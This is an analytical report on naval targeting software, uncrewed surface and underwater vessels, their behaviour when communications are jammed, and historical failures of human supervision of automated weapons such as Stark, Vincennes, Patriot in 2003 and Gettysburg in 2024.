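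People under pressure miss details that software can retain. In the third DASH experiment, participants often forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing of about 20 pages, whereas the best tools retained all of it. Retired Navy captains Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) argued in *Algorithms of Armageddon* that naval software of this kind would allow better decisions with "fewer people and fewer mistakes".

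Their argument is persuasive for errors that someone can anticipate, such as an out-of-date record. But a check that reads the same faulty database will repeat its mistake, so it needs an independent source. Staff also have to know which checks the software performs, and commanders have to spend some of the time saved on resolving warnings instead of attacking more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

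*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of the targeting software Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though this was the first generation of the software, used in a land war against militants.

### Why warships are harder targets

Most of this experience concerns fixed targets on land. A staff can check a building for weeks before an attack, and the typical danger is that nobody corrects an old error. Software that saves half an hour helps far more against a destroyer, which can move, but the staff has less time to check the result.

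A warship's crew will also try to deceive the software. If a decoy fools two different sensors, merging their reports will make the staff more confident in the mistake. Recognition software can also perform poorly without any deception. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon programme noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. They worked with its developers to improve it, which a fleet may not be able to do during a battle.

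Maven also depends on a steady supply of data, and a peer navy can attack the aircraft, satellites and radio links that provide it. Admiral Daryl Caudle (2026) told the Senate in *On the Posture of the United States Navy* that the fighting with Iran had confirmed that "moving combat ships at sea are hard targets". He was arguing for American warships, but an American staff would have the same difficulty targeting a peer's.

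Recent exercises at sea have tested only part of this problem. In Balikatan 2026, a US Marine regiment combined data from several countries' sensors, and Philippine aircraft used the result to sink an old warship. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes both target ships as decommissioned and "pre-arranged". The US Navy's *Juneau* exercise that June also used a decommissioned ship as its target. These exercises show that allied forces can share targeting data and coordinate an attack. To test whether a staff can find and identify a peer's warship in time, an exercise would need simulated missiles and a crewed ship free to hide, jam and use decoys.

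## What do distance and jamming require of uncrewed ships and submarines?

To find a peer's warships and fire at them, a navy has to put sensors and launchers where the enemy's missiles can reach them. An uncrewed ship, boat or submarine lets it do this without risking a crew. But the operator may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the enemy will try to cut the link. If the enemy succeeds, the vessel's software has to take over whatever the operator was doing.

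How hard it is for a vessel to operate alone depends on the function. A vessel that navigates alone follows a route and avoids collisions. A vessel that finds targets alone can pick out an enemy warship from everything else on the water. A vessel that fires alone launches a missile, or explodes against a hull, without an order from a person. A ship that can cross an ocean by itself may be unable to tell a frigate from a ferry, but publicity about "autonomous" vessels often fails to distinguish between these functions.

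### Why leave the crew ashore?

In a 2021 plan, the US Navy and Marine Corps said they wanted a large uncrewed ship to act as an "adjunct magazine", an extra set of missile launchers for the crewed fleet, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Unveils its Long-Range Plans for Unmanned Systems* (2021). They also wanted forces that could stay within range of an enemy's weapons while risking fewer people.

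A few extra launchers can substantially increase enemy losses. In Cowden's even exchange, six ships fire 48 missiles, 12 hit, and the enemy loses 4.55 of its six ships. An uncrewed vessel with a four-cell launcher would add four missiles. If they arrived with the rest, 16 would hit, enough to disable all six enemy ships.

Putting launchers on many hulls also limits what one hit can destroy. The Navy is paying an average of $40 million each for its new medium uncrewed vessels, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). If each carried four launch cells, 24 of them would match a destroyer's 96 cells for about $960 million. That is less than half the price of a new destroyer, though it excludes the missiles and probably the launchers. The fleet would lose four cells and no sailors if one vessel were destroyed, but it could lose all 96 cells and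 a crew of about 300 if the destroyer were.

These vessels are cheap only compared with a destroyer, which can defend itself. An enemy could sink an undefended $40 million vessel with a missile that costs a few million.

The Navy still has reason to plan for losses. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* cites wargames in which the United States loses dozens of ships in a war with China and runs out of long-range munitions within a week. Losses on that scale would be a reason to have no crew aboard some of the ships within China's reach.

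### Why remote control may fail

Remote control is easiest at short range. If one antenna is 16 metres above the water and the other is 4 metres up, the horizon formula gives a direct radio range of about 25 kilometres. Beyond that, an aircraft or satellite has to relay live video, because the radio frequencies that bend around the Earth carry too little data.

A jammer drowns out the signal at the receiver, and it benefits from being close because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a satellite 36,000 kilometres up and a jamming aircraft 36 kilometres from the vessel transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal arrives a million times stronger. If the satellite is 550 kilometres up, the jammer's signal is only about 230 times stronger. Antennas that receive mainly from the satellite's direction reduce this advantage further, so jamming doesn't always succeed.

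A peer can also attack the satellites. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile.

Even when the link works, sending continuous video can endanger the boat by giving away its position. The boat can avoid this by listening without replying. An officer could then still order it to cancel an attack, but could not see the target to check it.

Submarines have a harder problem, because seawater absorbs radio. A signal loses almost two-thirds of its strength every 8 centimetres at 10 megahertz, but only every 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz. The lower frequency can therefore reach a submarine at shallow depth, but it needs an enormous transmitter on shore and can send only text, and slowly. Sound travels much farther under water, but it takes over a minute to cover 100 kilometres, carries little data, and can reveal the sender. In practice, an uncrewed submarine has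 to navigate alone for most of its voyage or come up to put an antenna above the surface.

### What the vessels of 2026 have shown

The public record is strong on navigation and thin on the rest.

| Vessel | Navigating alone | Finding targets alone | Firing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahawk and Sea Hunter | Yes, over long distances | Surveillance only, by the maker's account | Not shown |
| New medium vessels | Yes, in trials | Not shown | Not shown |
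| Saildrone Surveyor | Yes | Identified a test radar with a helicopter's help | No, a person decided to fire |
| GARC | Probably | No, attacked an assigned hulk | Unclear |
| Corsair | Yes, by the maker's account | No, attacked a fixed site | Unclear |
| Orca | Built to do so | Not shown | Not shown |

In autumn 2026, the 42-metre Seahawk became the first medium uncrewed vessel to deploy operationally with a carrier group when it sailed with the *Theodore Roosevelt* group. Its maker, Leidos, says it avoids collisions, steers around restricted areas and switches to another communications path if the main one fails (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, 2026). In testing, it followed its waypoints without GPS. Its sister vessel, Sea Hunter, travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego.

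Seahawk works within the carrier group's command network, so people can direct it as long as its communication links work. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that it was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021 and that the Navy has not said what it carries now. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, told an audience to "imagine having more guns out there". His remark shows what the Navy hopes for, but it is weak evidence that Seahawk has any guns.

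The medium-vessel trials in the summer of 2026 tested newer designs. According to Richards (2026), the Navy had asked for vessels that could carry up to 25 tonnes for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate seas. Six of the seven companies completed the trials, and three of them won orders for ten vessels each. Naval Today lists tests of how well the vessels perceived their surroundings, followed the international rules for avoiding collisions and managed a long mission, but no weapons test. Detecting a ship to avoid it is much easier than recognising it as an enemy, because a vessel must keep clear of tankers and frigates alike and so doesn't need to tell them apart.

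At the Rim of the Pacific exercise that summer, a Saildrone Surveyor fired two small missiles off Hawaii, using target data for a craft standing in for a fast attack boat. Saildrone (2026) calls the system that fired them "a remotely operated combat system". TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026) explains that the boat sailed itself while people decided whether to fire. The makers announced two launches but did not report any hits. Lockheed Martin (2026) says the boat also worked with a helicopter to detect and identify a simulated enemy radar, which is a step towards finding targets.

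During the same exercise, the Navy attacked the retired assault ship *Peleliu* with GARCs, 16-foot boats packed with explosives. Reports differ on how much the boats did by themselves. *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (Newdick, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that one of two boats struck the ship using a "full autonomy package" from the company Anduril. *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (Naval News, 2026) describes the boats as "Navy-piloted" and says that two exploded. The two descriptions of how the boats were controlled could both be accurate, since an operator can drive a GARC by hand or give it a target to follow by radar (Military Times, 2026). In either case, people had assigned the target, an abandoned ship that other weapons had already hit.

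The United States has used drone boats in combat only once, on 12 July 2026, when three Corsair boats struck a submarine maintenance site at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. They approached "under autonomous control", according to New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026). CENTCOM's official statement, *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), does not specify who or what steered them. D'Urso's *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (2026) reports that the released footage includes video from one boat's final approach. The boat must have transmitted that video before it blew up, so a link was probably working almost to the end, and an operator could have been watching and perhaps steering.

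The target was a stationary dock that commanders had evidently chosen beforehand. The attack is also weak evidence about combat with a peer navy, because American aircraft had already been destroying coastal radars and air defences nearby. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) infers from the use of a boat in daylight that the base had become a fairly safe place to try out a new weapon. A month before the attack, a Corsair picked up two American helicopter crew members off Oman. A person probably steered it with a joystick, according to two experts cited in BBC News' *What we know about US sea drone used in helicopter crew rescue* (2026).

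The main American uncrewed submarine project is Orca, a vessel about 26 metres long built by Boeing. The Navy received the first one for testing in December 2023 and wants it to lay mines, including Hammerhead. For this, Orca would only need to navigate alone to a place people had chosen, because the mine would find and attack the target. No public account describes an Orca choosing or attacking a target itself. OKdiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) mentions a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine that fired an American heavyweight torpedo. This shows that such a craft can launch a large weapon, but not that it can select a target.

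The Navy has also used uncrewed submarines for tasks other than attack. Cao said it used underwater drones to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, and that it could not have done so in a contested area without them.

### What Ukraine's sea drones achieved

Ukraine has much more combat experience with uncrewed boats. Russia had crippled Ukraine's small navy, so Ukraine turned to explosive boats that cost far less than a warship. Newdick recounts how repeated attacks on ships and bases forced Russia to move much of its Black Sea Fleet out of occupied Crimea. The boats, together with aerial drones and cruise missiles, have kept Russia from freely using most of the Black Sea.

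Ukraine also uses its uncrewed boats to launch weapons. Its Magura boats have shot down Russian helicopters with adapted air-to-air missiles, and Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* that other boats carry strike drones. The Pentagon is studying the method for a possible conflict with China.

Ukraine achieved most of this by remote control. Its boats can follow a planned route, but operators have generally found the targets and steered the final attack using video sent over a satellite link. The campaign is good evidence that uncrewed boats can hurt a stronger navy, but it does little to show that they must choose their own targets. It also shows how much remote control depends on satellite coverage. In September 2022, Ukrainian boats heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost contact because the Starlink satellite service did not cover the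 area, and washed ashore without exploding.

Russia responded to a damaging attack in October 2022 by building up its harbour defences in Crimea, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026). A peer navy has had years to study such attacks and would probably have barriers, guns and patrol aircraft ready from the start.

### Five thousand miles of ocean

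Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, doubts that the success of uncrewed systems in Ukraine will carry over easily to the Pacific. In Venice in October 2026, he challenged people to try it when they have to "go across 5,000nmi of Pacific". Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* contrasts his remark with the success of these systems on land, but the objection applies to sea drones as well, because Sevastopol is only about 300 kilometres from Odesa.

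A GARC can go 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, a seventh of Caudle's distance. At that speed, the crossing would take more than nine days even with unlimited fuel. A medium vessel that just meets the Navy's requirement would have to refuel at least once, and it would arrive with no fuel left for the fight or the trip home. Slowing down would save fuel but lengthen the voyage. Either way, the vessel has to run for days or weeks with nobody aboard to repair a pump, and it needs satellites or relay aircraft to communicate for most of the trip.

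In The Independent's *Navy leader wants to move faster and leaner*, Caudle still calls for the Navy to rely more on drones and robotic systems. A fleet can reduce how far uncrewed boats must travel without refuelling by carrying small ones on larger ships, refuelling medium ones at sea, or storing them near the likely battlefield before a war. The destroyer *Chafee* practised refuelling with *Seahawk* in 2026.

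Navies in the Pacific can come closest to Ukraine's situation by storing boats near where they expect to fight. During the 2026 Balikatan exercise, Magura boats sank a target ship off Itbayat in the northern Philippines, according to Defence Blog's *UFORCE confirms Magura drones sank target ship at Balikatan 2026* (2026). Chase Tactical's *Green Berets Sink Ship With Explosive Drone Boat in Philippines Exercise* puts the exercise about 100 miles south of Taiwan and reports that American special forces steered the boats remotely. Small boats stored in that area could reach ships around Taiwan without crossing an ocean. But the target was a retired commercial vessel, and in a war China would watch those islands and try to jam the boats.

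Ukraine's methods apply best to defending a coast or strait with craft launched from nearby islands. They are much less suited to hunting a fleet in the open Pacific. Medium vessels and submarines have the range for that, but they have not yet shown that they can find targets on their own.

### What a vessel does when its link fails

Designers have to decide before a vessel sails what it will do if it loses its communications link. It can return, wait, continue its mission against targets a person has approved, or choose new targets itself.

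Returning home after losing contact is the option least dangerous to others, and it suits an unarmed scout with nothing urgent to report. As a general rule for armed vessels, it is nearly useless against a peer navy, because the enemy could send a whole squadron home by switching on a jammer. A vessel that takes the direct route back might also lead the enemy to the ship or base that launched it.

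If the vessel waits for its link to return, people keep control and the attack may still be possible later. The link may come back because a jammer has to keep transmitting, which exposes it to attack. But a surface vessel that drifts in one place is easy to sink or capture, and its missiles will not arrive with the rest of the salvo. Waiting suits a submarine better because it can hide.

Letting a vessel continue against approved targets after it loses contact makes it much more useful, because jamming no longer stops the attack. A person has still chosen what to hit, but that choice goes out of date, and boats are slow. A 35-knot boat sent against a destroyer 100 nautical miles away needs almost three hours to get there. At 30 knots, the destroyer could by then be anywhere in an area of about 23,000 square nautical miles. For a 480-knot missile fired from the same distance, the area would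 be only about 120 square nautical miles. If the destroyer fled at 30 knots, the boat would close on it at just five knots. Approval stays valid much longer for a ship tied up in port, or for the dock at Bandar Abbas. Approval to attack a moving ship needs to cover a small search area and expire after a short time, when the vessel waits or goes home.

A vessel that chooses new targets has the most military value in theory, because it could attack enemy ships that nobody had seen beforehand, even when jammed. It is also by far the most dangerous option. No one can check the target or call off the attack if a ceasefire begins or a friendly ship enters the area. A missile runs out of fuel within a few hours, while a medium vessel can search for four days at 25 knots and much longer at low speed. In the earlier example, a missile had a 17 percent chance of attacking one of the seven merchant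 ships in the area, and a vessel searching for several days might pass dozens of merchant ships.

American policy has long treated this last step differently from the others. Under the first version of Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications could attack only targets an operator had already selected. Under the present definitions, a vessel that attacked any other target would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior approval. In *U.S. companies Lockheed and Saildrone team up to weaponize sea drones*, Army Recognition expects armed Saildrones to have software boundaries, a person who approves each shot, and a remote abort. The boundaries would still work under jamming, but the approval and the abort need a link.

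For an attack on a peer's fleet, the best compromise is probably for a vessel that loses contact to continue the approved attack for a short time within a small area, then wait. This keeps much of the benefit of continuing while the approval still fits the situation. The case for letting vessels choose new targets is much weaker, because it depends on recognition software that no navy has publicly tested against a deceptive enemy.

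### Replicator's aims and results

In August 2023, the US deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would include boats as well as aircraft and would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. The aim was to offset China's larger numbers and to force the Pentagon to buy new technology faster.

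Replicator did speed up buying. Richards reports that officials awarded some contracts within three or four months of receiving the money. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the military had fielded only hundreds of systems by January 2026. The Pentagon kept many of the chosen systems secret, so it is hard to tell from the total how many were boats or what they could do without an operator.

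The Belfer Center argues that a defence of Taiwan will need fully autonomous weapons because jamming would make communication impossible in places. It cites Ukraine, where jamming and other defences had made drones less effective since late summer 2024 and some units had gone back to steering aerial drones by wire. A boat crossing hundreds of kilometres of sea can't easily use a wire, which strengthens the argument for autonomy at sea.

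Around the end of 2024, the same report estimated that such weapons were at least five years from being ready for use. AI has improved quickly since then, so the software may be ready sooner. But the report also cited limited battery power and a shortage of real data on Chinese forces in large-scale operations, which better software alone would not fix. Weapons that were ready might still go unused. The report considered a blockade China's most likely strategy, and it expected American leaders to keep autonomous weapons out of most of it because of the risk of escalation.

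### Reliability, seizure and cost

Uncrewed boats have a long history of breaking down. In August 1944, the US Navy sent radio-controlled boats full of explosives to clear obstacles off southern France. They worked at one group of beaches, but most malfunctioned at another, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly shipping. In a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck.

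Larger vessels have done better. Four of them covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles in a five-month Pacific deployment that ended in early 2024, "mostly" under autonomous control, according to Richards. Leidos counts 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation over more than a decade. That is impressive for a new technology, but it amounts to only about 580 days across several vessels, none of it under attack by a peer. Richards argues that operating such vessels repeatedly alongside destroyers would start to show how commanders can use them when communications degrade, which a solo endurance voyage cannot show.

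An uncrewed vessel also can't easily stop someone from taking it. A Chinese ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines in December 2016 and returned it days later. In 2022, Iranian forces twice seized Saildrones in the Middle East before releasing them. Those craft carried sensors, but a captured missile vessel could give the enemy its launcher, codes and the library it uses to recognise ships. The Navy could design a vessel to erase its data or sink itself if captured, but a false alarm would then wipe its data or sink it. Seizure is mainly a danger in peacetime or a crisis, since in open war the enemy would have more reason to sink a vessel than to board it.

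Whether the vessels save money depends on the alternative. A Corsair probably costs $1 million to $1.2 million, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. That is less than a Harpoon or Tomahawk missile, but many times the price of the guided bomb that an American aircraft could have dropped on Bandar Abbas at little risk. The boat is better value against a peer whose air defences keep aircraft away.

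Delays can also reduce the savings. By 2022, Orca was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate. The Navy is trying to avoid this with its medium vessels by leaving companies to pay much of the development cost. It aimed to have 36 in service by the end of September 2027 but has ordered 30, and it expects only the first of them by then.

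## How well do people supervise automated weapons under time pressure?

People who supervise a weapon can prevent a mistake only if they notice it in time and know what to do. The best-documented failures at sea happened in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate *Stark* reacted too late to a missile attack. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an airliner. Neither ship was fighting a peer navy, but both crews had only a few minutes to work out what an approaching aircraft was doing. Both ships' radars were tracking the aircraft correctly.

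### Seven minutes on each ship

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack on *Stark*, and the U.S. Navy (2018) later released his report with the opinions blacked out. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings on *Vincennes* are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The table compares the two timelines, with a few details about *Stark* from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The timelines count down to the minute the first missile hit *Stark* and the minute *Vincennes* fired. Distances are in nautical miles.

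| Minutes left | *Stark*, 17 May 1987 | *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | An operator reports that an Iraqi fighter will pass within 4 miles. The fighter's radar briefly locks on to the ship. | Iran Air Flight 655 takes off 47 miles away. The crew labels it "unknown-assumed enemy". |
| 6 | An operator asks to warn the fighter by radio. The officer in charge replies, "No, wait". | The airliner climbs through 2,500 feet. |
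| 4 | The fighter turns towards the ship from 32.5 miles away. Nobody notices. | An operator reports a military identification signal, and the crew relabels the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. |
| 3 | The fighter keeps closing. | The airliner climbs through 7,000 feet. One officer suggests that it may be a commercial flight. |
| 2 | The fighter launches its first missile. The officer in charge notices the turn. | The airliner is 20 miles away and at about 10,000 feet. The captain holds fire. |
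| 1 | The fighter launches its second missile. The crew sends two radio warnings. | The airliner climbs past 11,000 feet. An operator reports that it is descending. |
| 0 | The first missile hits, and the second follows within 30 seconds. | The ship fires two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. |

Thirty-seven sailors died on *Stark*. All of the roughly 290 people aboard the airliner died.

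### Why nobody on *Stark* fired

The crew of *Stark* knew where the Iraqi fighter was but did not expect it to attack. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, looking for ships trading with Iran, and the United States was on fairly good terms with Iraq. The ship's officers had been warned at a briefing that an Iraqi pilot might hit the wrong ship, but the officer in charge of the ship's defence expected this aircraft to fly past, and the watch prepared to collect data for a routine report.

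Automation played little part because most of it was off or broken. Phalanx, the close-in gun, stayed in standby throughout the attack, and its operator had gone to the toilet. The air search radar's automatic tracker was out of order. The ship's second-in-command was sitting at the weapons console and had to get up before another officer could start it. According to the Naval Institute, the operator of the receiver that detects missile radars had turned off its audible alarm because it sounded too easily.

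The silenced alarm was a failure in how people and equipment worked together. Crews learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds for nothing, so they may also ignore it when the threat is real. The other failures were mostly human. Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship against even the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

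Putting Phalanx in automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The gun was overdue for calibration and had a wiring fault, and the missiles arrived near the edge of its coverage. But the crew could have done much more with the time it had. Three days earlier, another Iraqi fighter had approached the destroyer *Coontz*. Her crew radioed it at 39 miles, turned the ship so that its weapons had a clear line of fire, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. That fighter never turned towards *Coontz*, so the crew did not have to decide whether to shoot.

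### What the *Vincennes* crew believed

*Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off. One of her two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to keep the other firing that books and equipment fell off the desks. Her captain, Will Rogers, also commanded two other warships. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats.

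The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 probably came from a device that was awkward to use. An operator can send a radio query to an aircraft, and its transponder replies with a code. On *Vincennes*, the device accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not update as the selected aircraft moved. The operator left the distance set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis system never recorded a military code from the airliner.

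The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Each operator could read an aircraft's altitude on a small display at his console, but the four large screens in front of the captain could not show it. The man who reported that the aircraft was descending had a display that showed it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without checking his own display, and later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them". Meanwhile, crew members were giving the correct altitudes in radio warnings to the aircraft, first 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

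Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the operator might have mixed up range and altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Range was falling as the aircraft approached, which makes this simpler explanation plausible too. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's version, describing the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists both claims among those that Fogarty's report contradicted.

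Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone was decisive. He argued that the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, because it had left a partly military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer warnings. Fogarty wrote that a captain who had relied only on the Aegis data might not have fired.

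If Crowe was right, correcting the data would not have been enough, because the crew's criteria for a threat also fitted an airliner. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, noted that the aircraft was sending out no fighter radar signals, and judged it harmless. This is some evidence against Crowe's view, but *Sides* was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for her.

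Fogarty lists the attack on *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. After that attack, American commanders in the Gulf had received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. This was a reasonable response to 37 deaths. But when crews have no better information about each aircraft than before, making them quicker to fire lowers the risk that they fail to stop an attacker by raising the risk that they shoot down a harmless aircraft.

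### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Army's Patriot system is a more automated weapon, though it is used on land. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the equipment to communicate with the wider air defence network.

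The crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed the missile was heading toward them. A person approved the shot but had little basis for challenging the classification. The first error was therefore in the design, and the arrangements under which the crew worked made it hard to catch.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare for a possible shot. The system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire. The false track was a technical failure, but the launch followed from a misunderstanding about what the system would do once the launchers were ready.

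A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles.

These numbers make supervision difficult even with very accurate software. Suppose the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An operator who had seen the software perform perfectly for weeks would have little reason to expect this.

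### How the Navy shot down its own jet

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) contrasts the Army, which trusted Patriot, with the Navy, which put more weight on human judgement aboard its Aegis ships. The contrast is useful, but human judgement did not prevent a friendly-fire accident in the Navy a month after the paper appeared.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck, and survived. About a minute later, the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

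TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones that night. *Gettysburg*'s crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles.

Several things that should have corrected this belief were not working properly. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. The system for identifying friendly aircraft was also failing, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know this. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

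A pilot then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain had still not ordered a ceasefire. So in addition to the failure to recognise the aircraft, the supervisors failed to use their power to stop the engagement once they had a strong reason to.

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. *Gettysburg* had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

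That summary leaves out the equipment faults. Navy officials told TWZ that the identification problem also affected other ships, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The accident is best understood as a failure of both people and machines, made worse because the people did not know which functions the machines had lost.

The 2024 case also complicates the lesson of *Vincennes*. In 1988, the ship's main computer was right and the crew would have done better to trust it more, whereas the crew in 2024 needed to trust its picture less. An instruction to rely on the system, or to be sceptical of it, would have helped on one ship and done harm on the other. Crews need a way to tell, within a minute or so, whether the system is right.

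### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, and gave some students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though their gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always reliable.

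Professionals can make the same mistake. In a related experiment with 25 airline pilots in a simulator, Mosier and her colleagues found that every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although other instruments showed that it was healthy. Pilots are more like a ship's crew than students are, but the sample is small, and shutting down one engine, unlike firing a missile, is a cautious response that a pilot may be able to reverse.

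In the largest study on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at images of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI's suggestion. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was hard or when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

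If the pattern holds for crews, a short introduction to a new system may make them dangerously overconfident, which is a concern for a navy that installs software faster than it trains people to use it. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public who were not under attack.

Most experiments with serving personnel have not measured how well they supervise automated weapons. The US Air Force's DASH experiments, for example, compared military planners with software, but the published results do not include how often officers catch bad recommendations. The Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed distrusted their system, so not all sailors over-rely on automation.

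### Why watching a machine is hard

People get worse at noticing rare events when they have little to do, so supervisors can fail even when they aren't overloaded. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators were missing submarines late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent after that.

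People can become worse at supervising a machine when it is consistently reliable. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had people do several tasks at once while an automated system watched for engine faults. People caught 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 percent when its reliability stayed constant. Operators of a weapon that has worked well for months are therefore poorly placed to catch its first mistake.

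Supervisors also lose practice. An operator who identifies aircraft by hand every day learns what a late airliner or a returning fighter looks like on the display. If software does this work, the operator may have to take over in the hardest cases without that experience. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the crew's formal authority.

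Taking over also takes time, because a person who has been watching passively must first work out what is happening. *Stark*'s officer needed about two minutes to notice that the fighter had turned, even though he was already paying attention to it. A fast sea-skimming missile may give only 26 seconds of warning, so a supervisor who doesn't already understand the situation is unlikely to do much more than let the automated weapon fire.

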